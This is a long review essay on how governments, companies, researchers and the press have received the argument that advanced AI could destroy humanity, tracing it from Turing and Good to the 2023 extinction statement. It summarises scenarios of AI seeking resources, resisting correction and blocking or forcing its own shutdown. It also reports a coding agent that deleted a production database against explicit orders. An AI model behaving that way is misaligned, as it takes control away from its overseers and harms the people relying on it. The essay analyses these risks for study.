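# How mainstream institutions have received the argument that advanced AI could destroy humanity

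## What the arguments claim and how to tell whether an institution has taken them up

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems more capable than people will cause human extinction or leave humanity permanently unable to decide its own future. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, all founding figures of computing, raised versions of this worry in the 1950s and 1960s. For decades afterwards, only a small group of philosophers and computer scientists worked on it. Its vocabulary has since spread to heads of government, legislators, company chiefs and newspaper editors. Observers disagree about how far these people share the concern, which is hard to settle because an institution can repeat a warning it doesn't believe, or act on one without repeating it.

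### The argument in its short form

1. AI may come to exceed human ability at the tasks that bring power, such as science, engineering, strategy and persuasion.
2. Its goals may differ from ours, because developers cannot fully specify or check the goals that training produces.
3. A capable system with almost any goal has reason to gain resources and to resist correction, since both help with almost any goal.
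4. If such a system is capable enough, it could succeed, and people would lose control for good.

The step about goals relies on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, so a machine does not acquire kinder goals merely by becoming more intelligent. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives an example in which someone asks a superintelligence (an AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all cognitive tasks) to solve a mathematical problem. The superintelligence turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.

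The step about resources and correction goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Burden (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, summarises Omohundro's argument that a system, whatever its goal, will pursue it more successfully if it stays in operation, keeps the goal unchanged, improves itself and acquires resources. Bostrom later called this pattern instrumental convergence. An off switch may not solve the problem. Burden describes a result by Soares and colleagues about a machine that picks whichever action it expects to score highest. If shutdown scores too low, the machine has reason to block the switch. If shutdown scores too high, it has reason to make people use the switch. If the designers balance the scores exactly, it has reason to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

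In a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, spelled the argument out as six premises about the years up to 2070:

- People will be able to build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it.
- They will have strong incentives to do so.
- Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that sometimes do and still look attractive to deploy.
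- Some deployed systems will seek power on a scale that does more than $1 trillion of damage.
- Some of this will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly everyone.
- That outcome would be an existential catastrophe.

He estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true, and arrived at about 5 per cent overall. By May 2022 he had raised the figure above 10 per cent. Because the probabilities are multiplied, an institution can find each premise more likely than not and still consider the conclusion unlikely. If it gives each of six such premises 60 per cent, the conclusion comes out below 5 per cent.

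Carlsmith also distinguishes this risk from an industrial accident. A capable system with the wrong goals would work against the people trying to stop it, whereas fallout from a nuclear plant is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup. Regulators usually tighten the rules after an accident, but Bostrom's 2002 paper pointed out that trial and error cannot work for a disaster that nobody recovers from.

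Critics dispute every step. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad grants that power helps with many goals but denies that anyone has shown AI agents would pursue it to the point of disempowering humanity. Experts disagree widely about how likely such an outcome is, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review for policymakers. Some find extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch the danger in time.

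### Misuse and gradual loss of influence

Misuse is often discussed under the same heading as loss of control. The British government treated them as separate risks at its AI Safety Summit in 2023, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) adopts the same division. In misuse, the AI does what a person asks and the harm comes from that person's intent, as when a terrorist wants help with a pathogen or a criminal with a cyberattack. A government can outlaw that kind of help without accepting any claim about machines with goals of their own. The two risks overlap in places, since a person could also instruct an AI system to escape human control, and the loss-of-control scenarios in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) range from accidental to intentional.

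The other related argument describes a slower process. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the American economy, and about 60 per cent of output goes to pay for labour. If AI systems replaced most workers, and then most decision-makers, that dependence would fade. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner wanted. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the general point that humans can lose control without AI gaining it. Critiques of the gradual account include *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which disputes the mechanism.

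These distinctions affect what counts as evidence. A rule against AI help with bioweapons shows that a legislature worries about misuse, and a programme for displaced workers shows that it worries about jobs. Neither shows that the legislature has taken up the argument that AI systems themselves could take control from people.

### Existential, extinction and catastrophic risk

Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk covers anything that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His later paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* sorts such risks into four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, a future that reaches its full technical powers in a dismally flawed form, and a good future that later developments ruin. Extinction risk is the narrower idea that every human dies. Greaves observes in *Concepts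 of existential catastrophe* that the heat death of the universe will finish humanity off eventually, so the catastrophe lies in dying out early. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) focuses on extinction because it is relatively concrete and because nearly everyone agrees that survival matters.

Catastrophic risk means very large harm short of extinction. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a 2025 law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident, according to a bill analysis for the California Assembly. In an Assembly analysis of an earlier version, the figure was 100 people, so the number is a legislative choice.

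Such a threshold is far below the scale of an existential catastrophe. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation Apollo Research, places AI disasters from the literature on a scale of economic damage. For illustration, it puts existential catastrophe at about $550 trillion, roughly 550,000 times California's property threshold. It also uses a cutoff from American homeland-security planning, $1.4 billion after inflation, below which an incident is a "deviation". Judged by economic damage alone, an AI incident costing $1.2 billion could be a catastrophe under Californian law but a deviation on the paper's scale.

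Definitions of loss of control vary even more. The existential argument depends on a sense in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it similarly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers any situation in which people cannot reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A bill by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes even behaviour contrary to a system's instructions. Stix and colleagues apply the European definition to a real case, in which an AI coding system wiped a company's production database after explicit orders to change nothing. They judge that the incident meets the European definition but not the safety report's, because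 the company easily regained control.

They also reviewed 130 works and found only 12 loss-of-control scenarios concrete enough to estimate their costs. Four end in extinction, and the rest range from pandemics and war to economic disruption and damaged infrastructure. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even a permanent loss of control could leave humanity alive but marginalized. A reader who finds "loss of control" in an official text therefore can't tell which outcomes it covers without a definition.

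### Four levels of uptake

Mainstream institutions are the bodies that govern, fund, inform or employ large numbers of people for general purposes: governments, legislatures, international bodies, large companies, universities and journals, and the press. Organisations that exist to reduce AI risk don't count, because they already take the argument seriously. The leading AI developers are harder to classify. OpenAI and Anthropic are large companies, but Thorstad also lists them among the organisations that devote significant resources to existential risk. They count as mainstream institutions, but their use of the vocabulary is weaker evidence of its spread than a finance ministry's would be.

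Uptake is how far an institution has acted on the argument, and it has four levels: mention, endorsement, duty and cost. Four invented institutions show the differences.

A ministry of industry might publish a ninety-page AI strategy that notes in one box that some scientists fear human extinction, then moves on to another topic. This counts as a mention, because the ministry has reported what others believe without committing itself to anything.

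If a national academy of engineering votes to declare, in its own name, that humanity could permanently lose control of AI and that governments should treat this as a priority, it has endorsed the claim that the risk is real, even if its grants still go to the same projects.

Suppose a cloud-computing company signs an agreement with its regulator to test every model it trains for the ability to evade oversight, and to report any failure within fifteen days. The agreement gives loss of control as the reason. The company has then accepted a duty, and others can find out if it breaks it.

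A parliament might ban the training of AI models above a certain size. The record of the debate might show that fear of losing control of AI decided the vote. If a foreign developer then cancels a data centre and the jobs go elsewhere, and the members keep the ban having expected this, the parliament has borne a cost.

Real cases are harder to classify. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", as *Affirmative safety* (2024) recounts. They signed as individuals, which leaves open whether their companies endorsed it too. António Guterres, as United Nations Secretary-General, called on world leaders to manage an "existential threat" from AI. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares his words with existing regulation, which deals piecemeal with issues such as consumer safety, privacy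 and discrimination. SB 53 imposes a duty on developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. One of the covered dangers is a model "evading the control" of its developer or user, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. But the duty begins at fifty casualties, so it would make sense even to a legislator who had never considered extinction.

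At the two upper levels, an institution's reason for acting matters as much as the act. If a company delays a model because the model leaks customer data, the delay is evidence of concern about privacy, not about human extinction. The levels also don't form a strict sequence, since an institution can accept a duty while its staff carry on as before. Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for cases where an organisation adopts a formal policy that its daily work does not follow.

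### Words, silence and weak action

Public statements are weak evidence that an institution has taken up the argument. A minister who mentions extinction may be worried, or may want to look serious at a summit, and would use the same words either way. Silence is no better evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* says that people in policy circles often regard loss of control as speculative and close to science fiction. An official who does take it seriously therefore has a reason to file the work under "security" or "resilience", where a keyword count would miss it.

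Weak action is just as ambiguous and does not prove bad faith, since an institution that does little may think the risk is real but small or distant. The Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) takes roughly this position. It accepts that the danger must eventually be faced but, based on how AI systems performed in mid-2025, recommends that policymakers spend most of their effort on more urgent harms. How small a risk must be to justify neglect depends on whose lives count. Bostrom includes future generations, at least 10<sup>16</sup> possible lives on his most conservative estimate, so cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. Even if an institution counts only the roughly eight billion people alive today, a one-in-a-thousand chance that everyone dies amounts to about eight million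 expected deaths.

An institution may instead think the risk is real but beyond its power to address. A country with no large AI developer can do little about how developers elsewhere train their models. Even a powerful government faces what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an evidence dilemma, because acting early on thin evidence may be useless or harmful, while waiting may leave society exposed. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for dealing with the gradual version of the danger.

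An institution may also take no action because it has read the argument, found it weak and concluded that the claim is false. This would explain silence and passing mentions well, but it is a poor explanation for endorsement unless the institution signed a statement it did not believe.

The three readings predict somewhat different conduct. An institution that thinks the risk is small should still take precautions that require little money or effort. One that lacks power should ask for it, or press those who have it. One that rejects the argument should decline to endorse it. The remaining possibility is discounting, in which an institution gives a risk less weight in its decisions than its own statements imply. The evidence for discounting is strongest when an institution has acknowledged the risk in its own name, has the power to reduce it, and knows of a measure within its means but does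 not take it.

### The claim to test

The central claim is that the vocabulary of AI risk spreads faster than concern about it. Concern here means the weight an institution gives the risk in its decisions, not how anxious people feel. In most fields of policy people talk before they legislate, so a delay alone would not establish the claim. The gap between vocabulary and concern would have to persist or widen after an institution has had the time and means to act.

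Several findings would count against it. Duties and costs might come at the same time as the words, or before them. Institutions might spend roughly what their stated probabilities call for. Or institutions might talk less about the risk while duties increase, and there was a hint of this in 2025. Policymakers at that year's AI summit in Paris moved away from existential risk, as Brookings noted with approval, but California also enacted SB 53 that year, and the European code listed loss of control among the systemic risks that developers must assess.

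Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the claim. Historical records can show when an idea arrived and who spread it, though they overrepresent people who wrote things down. Studies of language and of the research community can show how often people use a term and what they mean by it, but not whether they are sincere. Official texts show exactly which duties exist, but not whether anyone performs them. Company conduct comes closest to showing what a firm gives up by acting on the arguments, but a firm that delays a product usually has several reasons and publishes the one that makes it look best.

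Reports from legislatures record what members ask and how they vote, often during a period of alarm that may pass. Surveys measure private opinion, including the opinion that the risk is negligible, so they are the best way to check whether an institution has discounted the argument or simply disbelieves it. Their results still depend on the wording and on who replies. Experiments can isolate a cause, such as whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms, but volunteers' answers on a screen are weak evidence of how a minister would spend a budget.

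## The historical record, from 1950 to the 2023 statement on extinction

### Turing, Wiener and Good

Alan Turing's paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) is about whether machines can think, and he dealt with the fear of thinking machines in a few lines. He wrote that some people hope machines cannot think because the consequences would be too dreadful, and he thought these people needed consolation more than refutation. Burden quotes his admission that he had no "very convincing arguments of a positive nature" for his views. In a 1951 talk in Manchester he was blunter, and told his audience to expect "machines to take control" at some stage. The computer scientist David Krueger later used that line in *Facing AI extinction* (2023) against colleagues who played the danger down. But the talk did not appear in print during Turing's lifetime, so hardly anyone could have answered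 it. The philosophers who replied to the 1950 paper mostly argued about whether a machine could think, and did not discuss whether machines would take control.

In a 1960 essay in *Science*, Norbert Wiener warned that the catastrophe "of the dominance of the machine comes nearer and nearer" as machines improve. He advised people to be sure that the purpose they put into a machine was the one they wanted. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang 2024) treats the essay as an ancestor of today's existential-risk arguments. Four months after Wiener's essay, *Science* printed a refutation by Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer whose checkers program had learned to play better than he did. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie, that it has no will, and that nothing comes out of it that nobody has put in.

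That is a good reply to someone who thinks machines will develop desires of their own, but it doesn't address Wiener's point about purposes, since a machine without a will can still carry out the wrong instruction very effectively. The misunderstanding persisted into 2023, when Krueger told Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press that scientists still hesitated to speak up because they didn't want to seem to be suggesting AI "consciousness or AI doing something magic".

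I. J. Good wrote his 1965 paper largely to argue for building an ultraintelligent machine, though it is now a standard citation for the danger of one. Its first sentence said that the survival of man depends on the early construction of such a machine, which Good defined as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He mentioned the danger only in a subordinate clause, writing that the machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". By 1998, according to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, Good suspected that "survival" in the paper's first sentence should be "extinction".

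Burden's history names few people who took the theme further before 1993, when the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote of the possible "physical extinction of the human race". The gap is hard to interpret, because Good's colleagues may have considered his proviso and dismissed it, or they may never have noticed it.

### The small groups of the 2000s

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build advanced AI. In what he called his default scenario, the first self-improving AI would have, at least potentially, nearly absolute physical power over the world. He hoped to make that AI "Friendly", meaning benevolent towards people. The institute later stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and turned to its dangers, though Burden cannot date the change. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Much of the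 discussion of AI's dangers took place in research centres like these and in online communities.

Outsiders who noticed these ideas were unimpressed. In *Our Final Century*, the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and the futurist Ray Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture. Rees took extinction seriously, and his book is about whether humanity will survive the century, but he found this route to extinction implausible. Burden calls his scepticism perfectly reasonable, since nobody at that stage had a formal framework or observations to support such grand claims.

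In 2009, a panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society in the field, reported similar overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control, although its members wanted more research on keeping complex systems predictable. This is probably the clearest early case of a mainstream body considering the argument and finding it unconvincing.

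Philanthropists were almost as hard to persuade. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in 2012 why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute. One of his objections was that developers could build AI as a tool that displays its results, as mapping software shows a route, and leave any action to people. Within a few years he changed his mind about the importance of AI risk, and Open Philanthropy, which he helped run, became one of the field's main funders.

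### How AI researchers received *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument into the newspapers and drew praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk. Working researchers' reactions are harder to establish, because conversations in laboratories leave few documents. One detailed account is Krueger's memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*. He went into AI largely because he feared human extinction, and in 2013 he became a master's student at the University of Montreal, then a centre of deep learning (the method behind today's AI systems). He has a stake in the story, because he later founded an advocacy nonprofit called Evitable, according to the podcast For Humanity. He also told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course.

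Krueger had thought the experts might have good reasons not to worry, or might even look forward to AI replacing humanity, but he decided that most of them hadn't really thought about it. When a labmate asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI, he said it would eat the earth, and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. After Bostrom's book came out, he recalls, nearly all AI researchers were annoyed by what they saw as ignorant speculation and engaged with it only because they felt they needed to defend themselves in public.

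Yoshua Bengio, who was one of Krueger's supervisors and now campaigns on the danger himself, put the worry down to people reading too much science fiction. He played it down on Radio-Canada and posted the broadcast to his group's mailing list. Krueger objected, and the thread ran to 66 replies, 11 from Bengio. This suggests that Bengio, at least by then, was engaging with the argument at some length, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers hadn't thought about it. Krueger rates the opposing arguments as poor in general, and the one he remembers most vividly is Bengio's remark that whales have bigger brains than humans and aren't superintelligent. His judgment may be right, but it may also reflect people's tendency to remember the worst thing an opponent said.

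Critics could dismiss Bostrom as a philosopher, but not Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who co-wrote the main AI textbook. Russell had raised the subject on a conference panel in 2013, and in April 2014 he published an article on it with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that AI's long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

Russell's intervention seems to have changed how people dismissed the argument more than it changed their minds. People in Krueger's circle wrote Russell off as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the older approach that machine learning had overtaken. Reporters wanted to hear from the pioneers of deep learning, and Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun all played down the danger. Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His objection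 was about timing, and it was natural for anyone who expected human-level AI to take a century, as Krueger himself had until late 2012.

### Softer wording for a wider coalition, 2015 to 2017

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tegmark had co-founded, published an open letter on AI. The signatories called for research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial" while avoiding "potential pitfalls". The letter does not mention extinction or the possibility that machines might resist shutdown, but a longer document on research priorities that accompanied it does raise the second possibility. In his reply to Bengio, Krueger quoted its statement that a system that picks the best actions for completing its task "would rationally avoid" being deactivated or repurposed.

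In the same email, Krueger complained that the document lacked urgency and wrote that this was "probably a deliberate move to gain wider support". He gives no date for the email, but he mentions Musk's $10 million gift in connection with the institute, which Musk announced in January 2015. The email is better evidence than the memoir around it because he wrote it without knowing how the story would turn out, though he was still guessing at other people's motives. It also contains a hint that readers could miss the stronger claim. Bengio had circulated a popular article critical of the letter, and Krueger pointed out that the article's author had since admitted to underplaying the institute's interest in superintelligence.

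*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues at Google, OpenAI and two universities, did much to make the subject respectable in machine learning. Its running example is a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase. Amodei and his co-authors argued that researchers could discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligence. This allowed people who didn't accept the existential argument to join the field, so writing a paper on "AI safety" was no longer good evidence that a researcher accepted it. Krueger noticed a change in how people responded to him. When he told strangers at conferences that he was trying to stop AI from killing everyone, they would say that it sounded cool and tell him about their own work on computer vision.

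The Asilomar principles came out of a conference in January 2017. The Future of Life Institute kept only those principles that at least 90 per cent of the participants supported. One of them calls for efforts against existential risk "commensurate with their expected impact". A sceptic could comfortably sign that, because someone who puts the probability of catastrophe near zero also puts the expected impact near zero, and so commits to very little.

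In October 2016 Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo raised a different objection in a *Nature* comment, *There is a blind spot in AI research*. They argued that fears about AI's future effects were distracting researchers from the real risks of systems already in use. Their objection is more durable than Ng's because they could keep making it for as long as deployed systems harmed people, whereas his loses its force if AI advances quickly.

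### The pause letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) demanded that all AI laboratories stop training anything more powerful for at least six months. It has gathered more than 31,000 signatures. The letter is less specific about the harm than about the pause. The signatories wrote of "profound risks to society and humanity" and, in the closing paragraph, grouped AI with other technologies that have "potentially catastrophic effects on society". They asked whether people should risk losing control of their civilization, but the word "extinction" does not occur in the body of the letter. Daily Maverick's reprint, *Pause giant AI experiments, Musk and other experts urge* (2023), included a note above the text explaining that the organiser works to reduce existential risk.

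Critics objected at once. Fortune (2023) reported Ng's view that a government moratorium on technologies officials don't understand would be "awful innovation policy", and a complaint from the linguist Emily Bender that the letter fed the hype about AI while claiming to warn of its dangers. Bender had co-written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critical paper on language models that the letter cites in support. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, her co-author Margaret Mitchell objected that nobody could tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4, and that ignoring present harms was a privilege "some of us don't have".

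That paper's four listed authors then issued a joint statement. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. The DAIR Institute's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* attributes the harms to people and companies that deploy automated systems. The two sides could therefore have supported some of the same rules for incompatible reasons.

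The letter also had practical weaknesses. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021, giving about €3.5 million, and some early signatures were fake, including those of LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Krueger reported in April that the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, laughed at a briefing when a reporter asked whether it was crazy to worry that AI would kill literally everyone. When Hinton spoke publicly about the danger in May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), two professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, warned against science fiction "dressed up as science".

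### Why "risk of extinction"

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories declared that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, explained the wording in *How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*. He said "existential risk" would have made it a "Rorschach-test type of statement", because the phrase means different things to different people. "Extinction" made clear that the concern wasn't economic ruin, he explained, although many of the people involved worried about other risks too.

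The brevity was also deliberate. Hendrycks wanted to unite people who disagreed about which dangers were likely and what to do about them, and he told Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, that a menu of 30 interventions would have diluted the message. As a result, DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* points out, the sentence contains nothing about what the risks are, how severe they are, how to reduce them or who should do it.

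The March 2023 letter called for a pause but described the harm loosely. The May statement named the harm as extinction but demanded nothing definite, so its signatories acknowledged the risk without taking on any obligation to act on it. This suited people who had objected to the March letter. Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had rejected the pause, O'Brien reported, but the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the May statement, as did Microsoft's chief technology and science officers. Meta's leaders did not.

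Hendrycks also wanted to make private opinion public. He told Roose that the statement was a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private, and that people wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers". The order of recruitment fits this aim, since the text went first to a few eminent researchers, including Hinton, and then to the AI companies, where some employees signed. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisers verified signatories by email or personal contact. They thus avoided the false signatures that had embarrassed the organisers of the March open letter.

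Signatories also interpreted the statement's reference to extinction differently. Two days after the statement appeared, the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he had signed it but did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear weapons, which seemed to him to belong in the same category as AI, and he called matching the effort that society spends on future pandemics "a really low bar". He added that he should learn not to sign group statements. Scott Niekum, a roboticist who signed, gave NPR (2023) reasons ranging from effects on minority populations to long-term catastrophe. Fast Company's *What is the real point of all these letters warning about AI* quoted another signatory, who said the sentence "sounds true" to people with different views of the problem.

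### How the press and critics answered

Within a day, journalists were replacing Hendrycks's chosen noun, "extinction", with other terms. Roose's headline has "risk of extinction", but his first sentence has "an existential threat to humanity", and NPR used nearly the same phrase. Fung (2023), in *AI industry and researchers sign statement warning of 'extinction' risk*, wrote of "global annihilation" for CNN. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether the statement was a marketing ploy. That suspicion is reasonable for executives, who gain if customers think their product is immensely powerful. It is less plausible for Hinton, who had just left Google, or for people who were making the argument before any company sold chatbots.

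Heaven collected scornful responses from the next two weeks. LeCun called the talk of doom "preposterously ridiculous", and Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, called it an absurd use of people's time. Jenna Burrell of the research organisation Data and Society thought it was a way to skim over the harm AI was already doing. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, said there was no more evidence for these risks than there had been in 1950. She had a point about the later steps of the argument, and Roose noted that researchers sometimes did not fully explain how the disaster would happen. But the evidence for the first step, the growth of machine ability, had clearly changed since 1950, when Turing admitted he had little.

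Other critics were more polite. *Existential Risk? I Don't Get It!*, a letter in the newsletter of DeepLearning.AI, the education company that Ng founded, expressed real respect for some of the signatories. In *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks*, published in The Conversation, a group of AI researchers argued that superintelligence was even more speculative than human-level AI, and that decision-making systems in daily use deserved the attention. *Nature* returned to the position of its 2016 comment, this time in an editorial that called existential-risk narratives "not constructive" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks, as quoted in Price and Connelly's *Nature and the Machines* (2023).

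Price and Connelly wrote in reply to that editorial. Hendrycks had already answered in a tweet, reported by Fung, that societies can manage several risks at once and that ignoring present harms would be as reckless as considering only them. In August, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* for talking about both present harms and extinction. The two sides disagreed about whether concern about extinction takes attention away from present harms. That is an empirical question, but in these exchanges people mostly argued it from intuition.

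Governments changed their tone quickly. When a reporter asked about the statement at the White House, "no one laughed", Zvi Mowshowitz noted with satisfaction in his newsletter *AI #14*. The press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, replied that AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time and that its risks had to be mitigated. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". Neither of them said in those replies that AI might kill everyone. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, went further that September and used the statement's wording in a speech to the European Parliament (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, *AI going rogue?*, 2026).

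### Krueger's memory and the documents

Krueger ends the first part of his memoir by claiming that the world's leading AI experts signed a statement he initiated, "validating my concerns about human extinction". Other accounts support his claim that he initiated it. On the day of publication Hendrycks tweeted that Krueger had first proposed the statement, and O'Brien described him as an academic who had helped push for it.

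His recollection of years of mockery has weaker support. He told O'Brien the same thing in 2023, so he did not invent it for the memoir, but both accounts are his own. Ng's line about Mars and the laughter at the White House make it believable but don't confirm any particular conversation. He is less reliable on dates. He first implied that Russell began to speak out after *Superintelligence* appeared, and later corrected this to 2013. He also believed he was the first person to enter AI largely out of fear of extinction, until he learned that his former internship supervisor Owain Evans had done so a couple of years earlier. He acknowledged both errors, which were small, but each had made him look more alone than he was.

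The documents support his account except for the word "validating". They record who signed, when, and under what wording. Schneier signed but doesn't share the concern, and Krueger himself told O'Brien in 2023 that he was not wedded to any particular kind of risk.

Nobody knows how many of the several hundred signatories shared Schneier's reservations. Hendrycks thought that many researchers were more worried in private than they let on. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan thought that most signatories believed runaway AI was still a way off and would take a significant scientific advance, and Schneier quotes them with approval. The signatures are compatible with either view. Schneier's reservations are public only because he writes a blog. Even less is known about the researchers who saw the statement and didn't sign. LeCun's reasons are on record, but most of the others left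 none, and some of them may have been more frightened than Schneier was.

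## Studies of the research community and of the words "AI safety"

The list of people who signed the 2023 statement about extinction doesn't explain how a small field came to be in a position to circulate it. Ahmed and colleagues at Princeton studied that field in a 2024 article in *First Monday*. They examined its epistemic culture, meaning the shared values and working habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge and whom to believe.

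### How the community recruits, argues and pays

Ahmed and colleagues argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "AI safety epistemic community". The groups include effective altruists, who try to do the most good with limited money and time; longtermists, who give great moral weight to future generations; and people who came to the subject by studying existential risk.

The study covers four kinds of activity that support one another. Online community-building, through web forums and career advice, brings in recruits. Forecasts put dates and probabilities on events that nobody has observed. Research papers turn the worry into technical problems, and prize competitions draw newcomers to questions the community already considers important. The study opens with an invented student who reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus society, takes a job building language models,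 and spends her free time on the forums reading about how to make them safer.

Funding also helped the field. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to it through his Future Fund. The fund dissolved after his exchange went bankrupt, but the community continued.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites two warnings from the study: the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, which may lead its members to think alike, and a fairly small group has a great deal of influence on policy.

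The first warning is hard to assess because Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine neighbouring communities in depth. Friendship, jargon and reputation hold many research fields together, so a study of one field can't show that it is unusually closed. The article also appeared in a special issue whose editors had taken a side. In *Introduction for the special issue*, Burrell and Metcalf (2024) argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. Burrell had also criticised the 2023 statement.

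Interviews give a slightly different picture. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports on 17 conversations with AI safety experts. Many thought the main threat was a takeover by AI with the wrong goals, but there was more opposition to such standard views than McLean had expected. He asked people to give their own views rather than defer to others, which probably brought out disagreements that would not show up in a forum thread. But one of the questions was which research would reduce existential risk the most, so the interviews were better suited to finding disagreement about the details than about the premise that AI poses such a risk.

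The second warning concerns a causal claim. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community will keep its influence on the debate because its members work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations. Job histories and interviews can show that a member worked in a ministry and what she hoped to do there, but not that the ministry would have decided differently without her. To show that, a researcher would need drafts that changed after her advice, or a similar ministry that had no such adviser. Officials also had another reason to listen to the community in the spring of 2023, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had just appeared.

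### Famous voices and three manifestos

Galanos's lecture *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk* covers a wider range of groups, from people who expect a singularity to people who mainly expect job losses. It applies a method called the social construction of technology, in which a researcher identifies the groups with a stake in a technology, records what it means to each, and follows the contest until one meaning prevails.

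Galanos gives a large role to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, who popularised doomsday scenarios between 2014 and 2018 with little or no knowledge of AI programming. In an earlier paper, Galanos (2019) calls such figures "expanding experts" and traces how their press statements affected government documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. He also finds that AI experts were largely absent from the debate.

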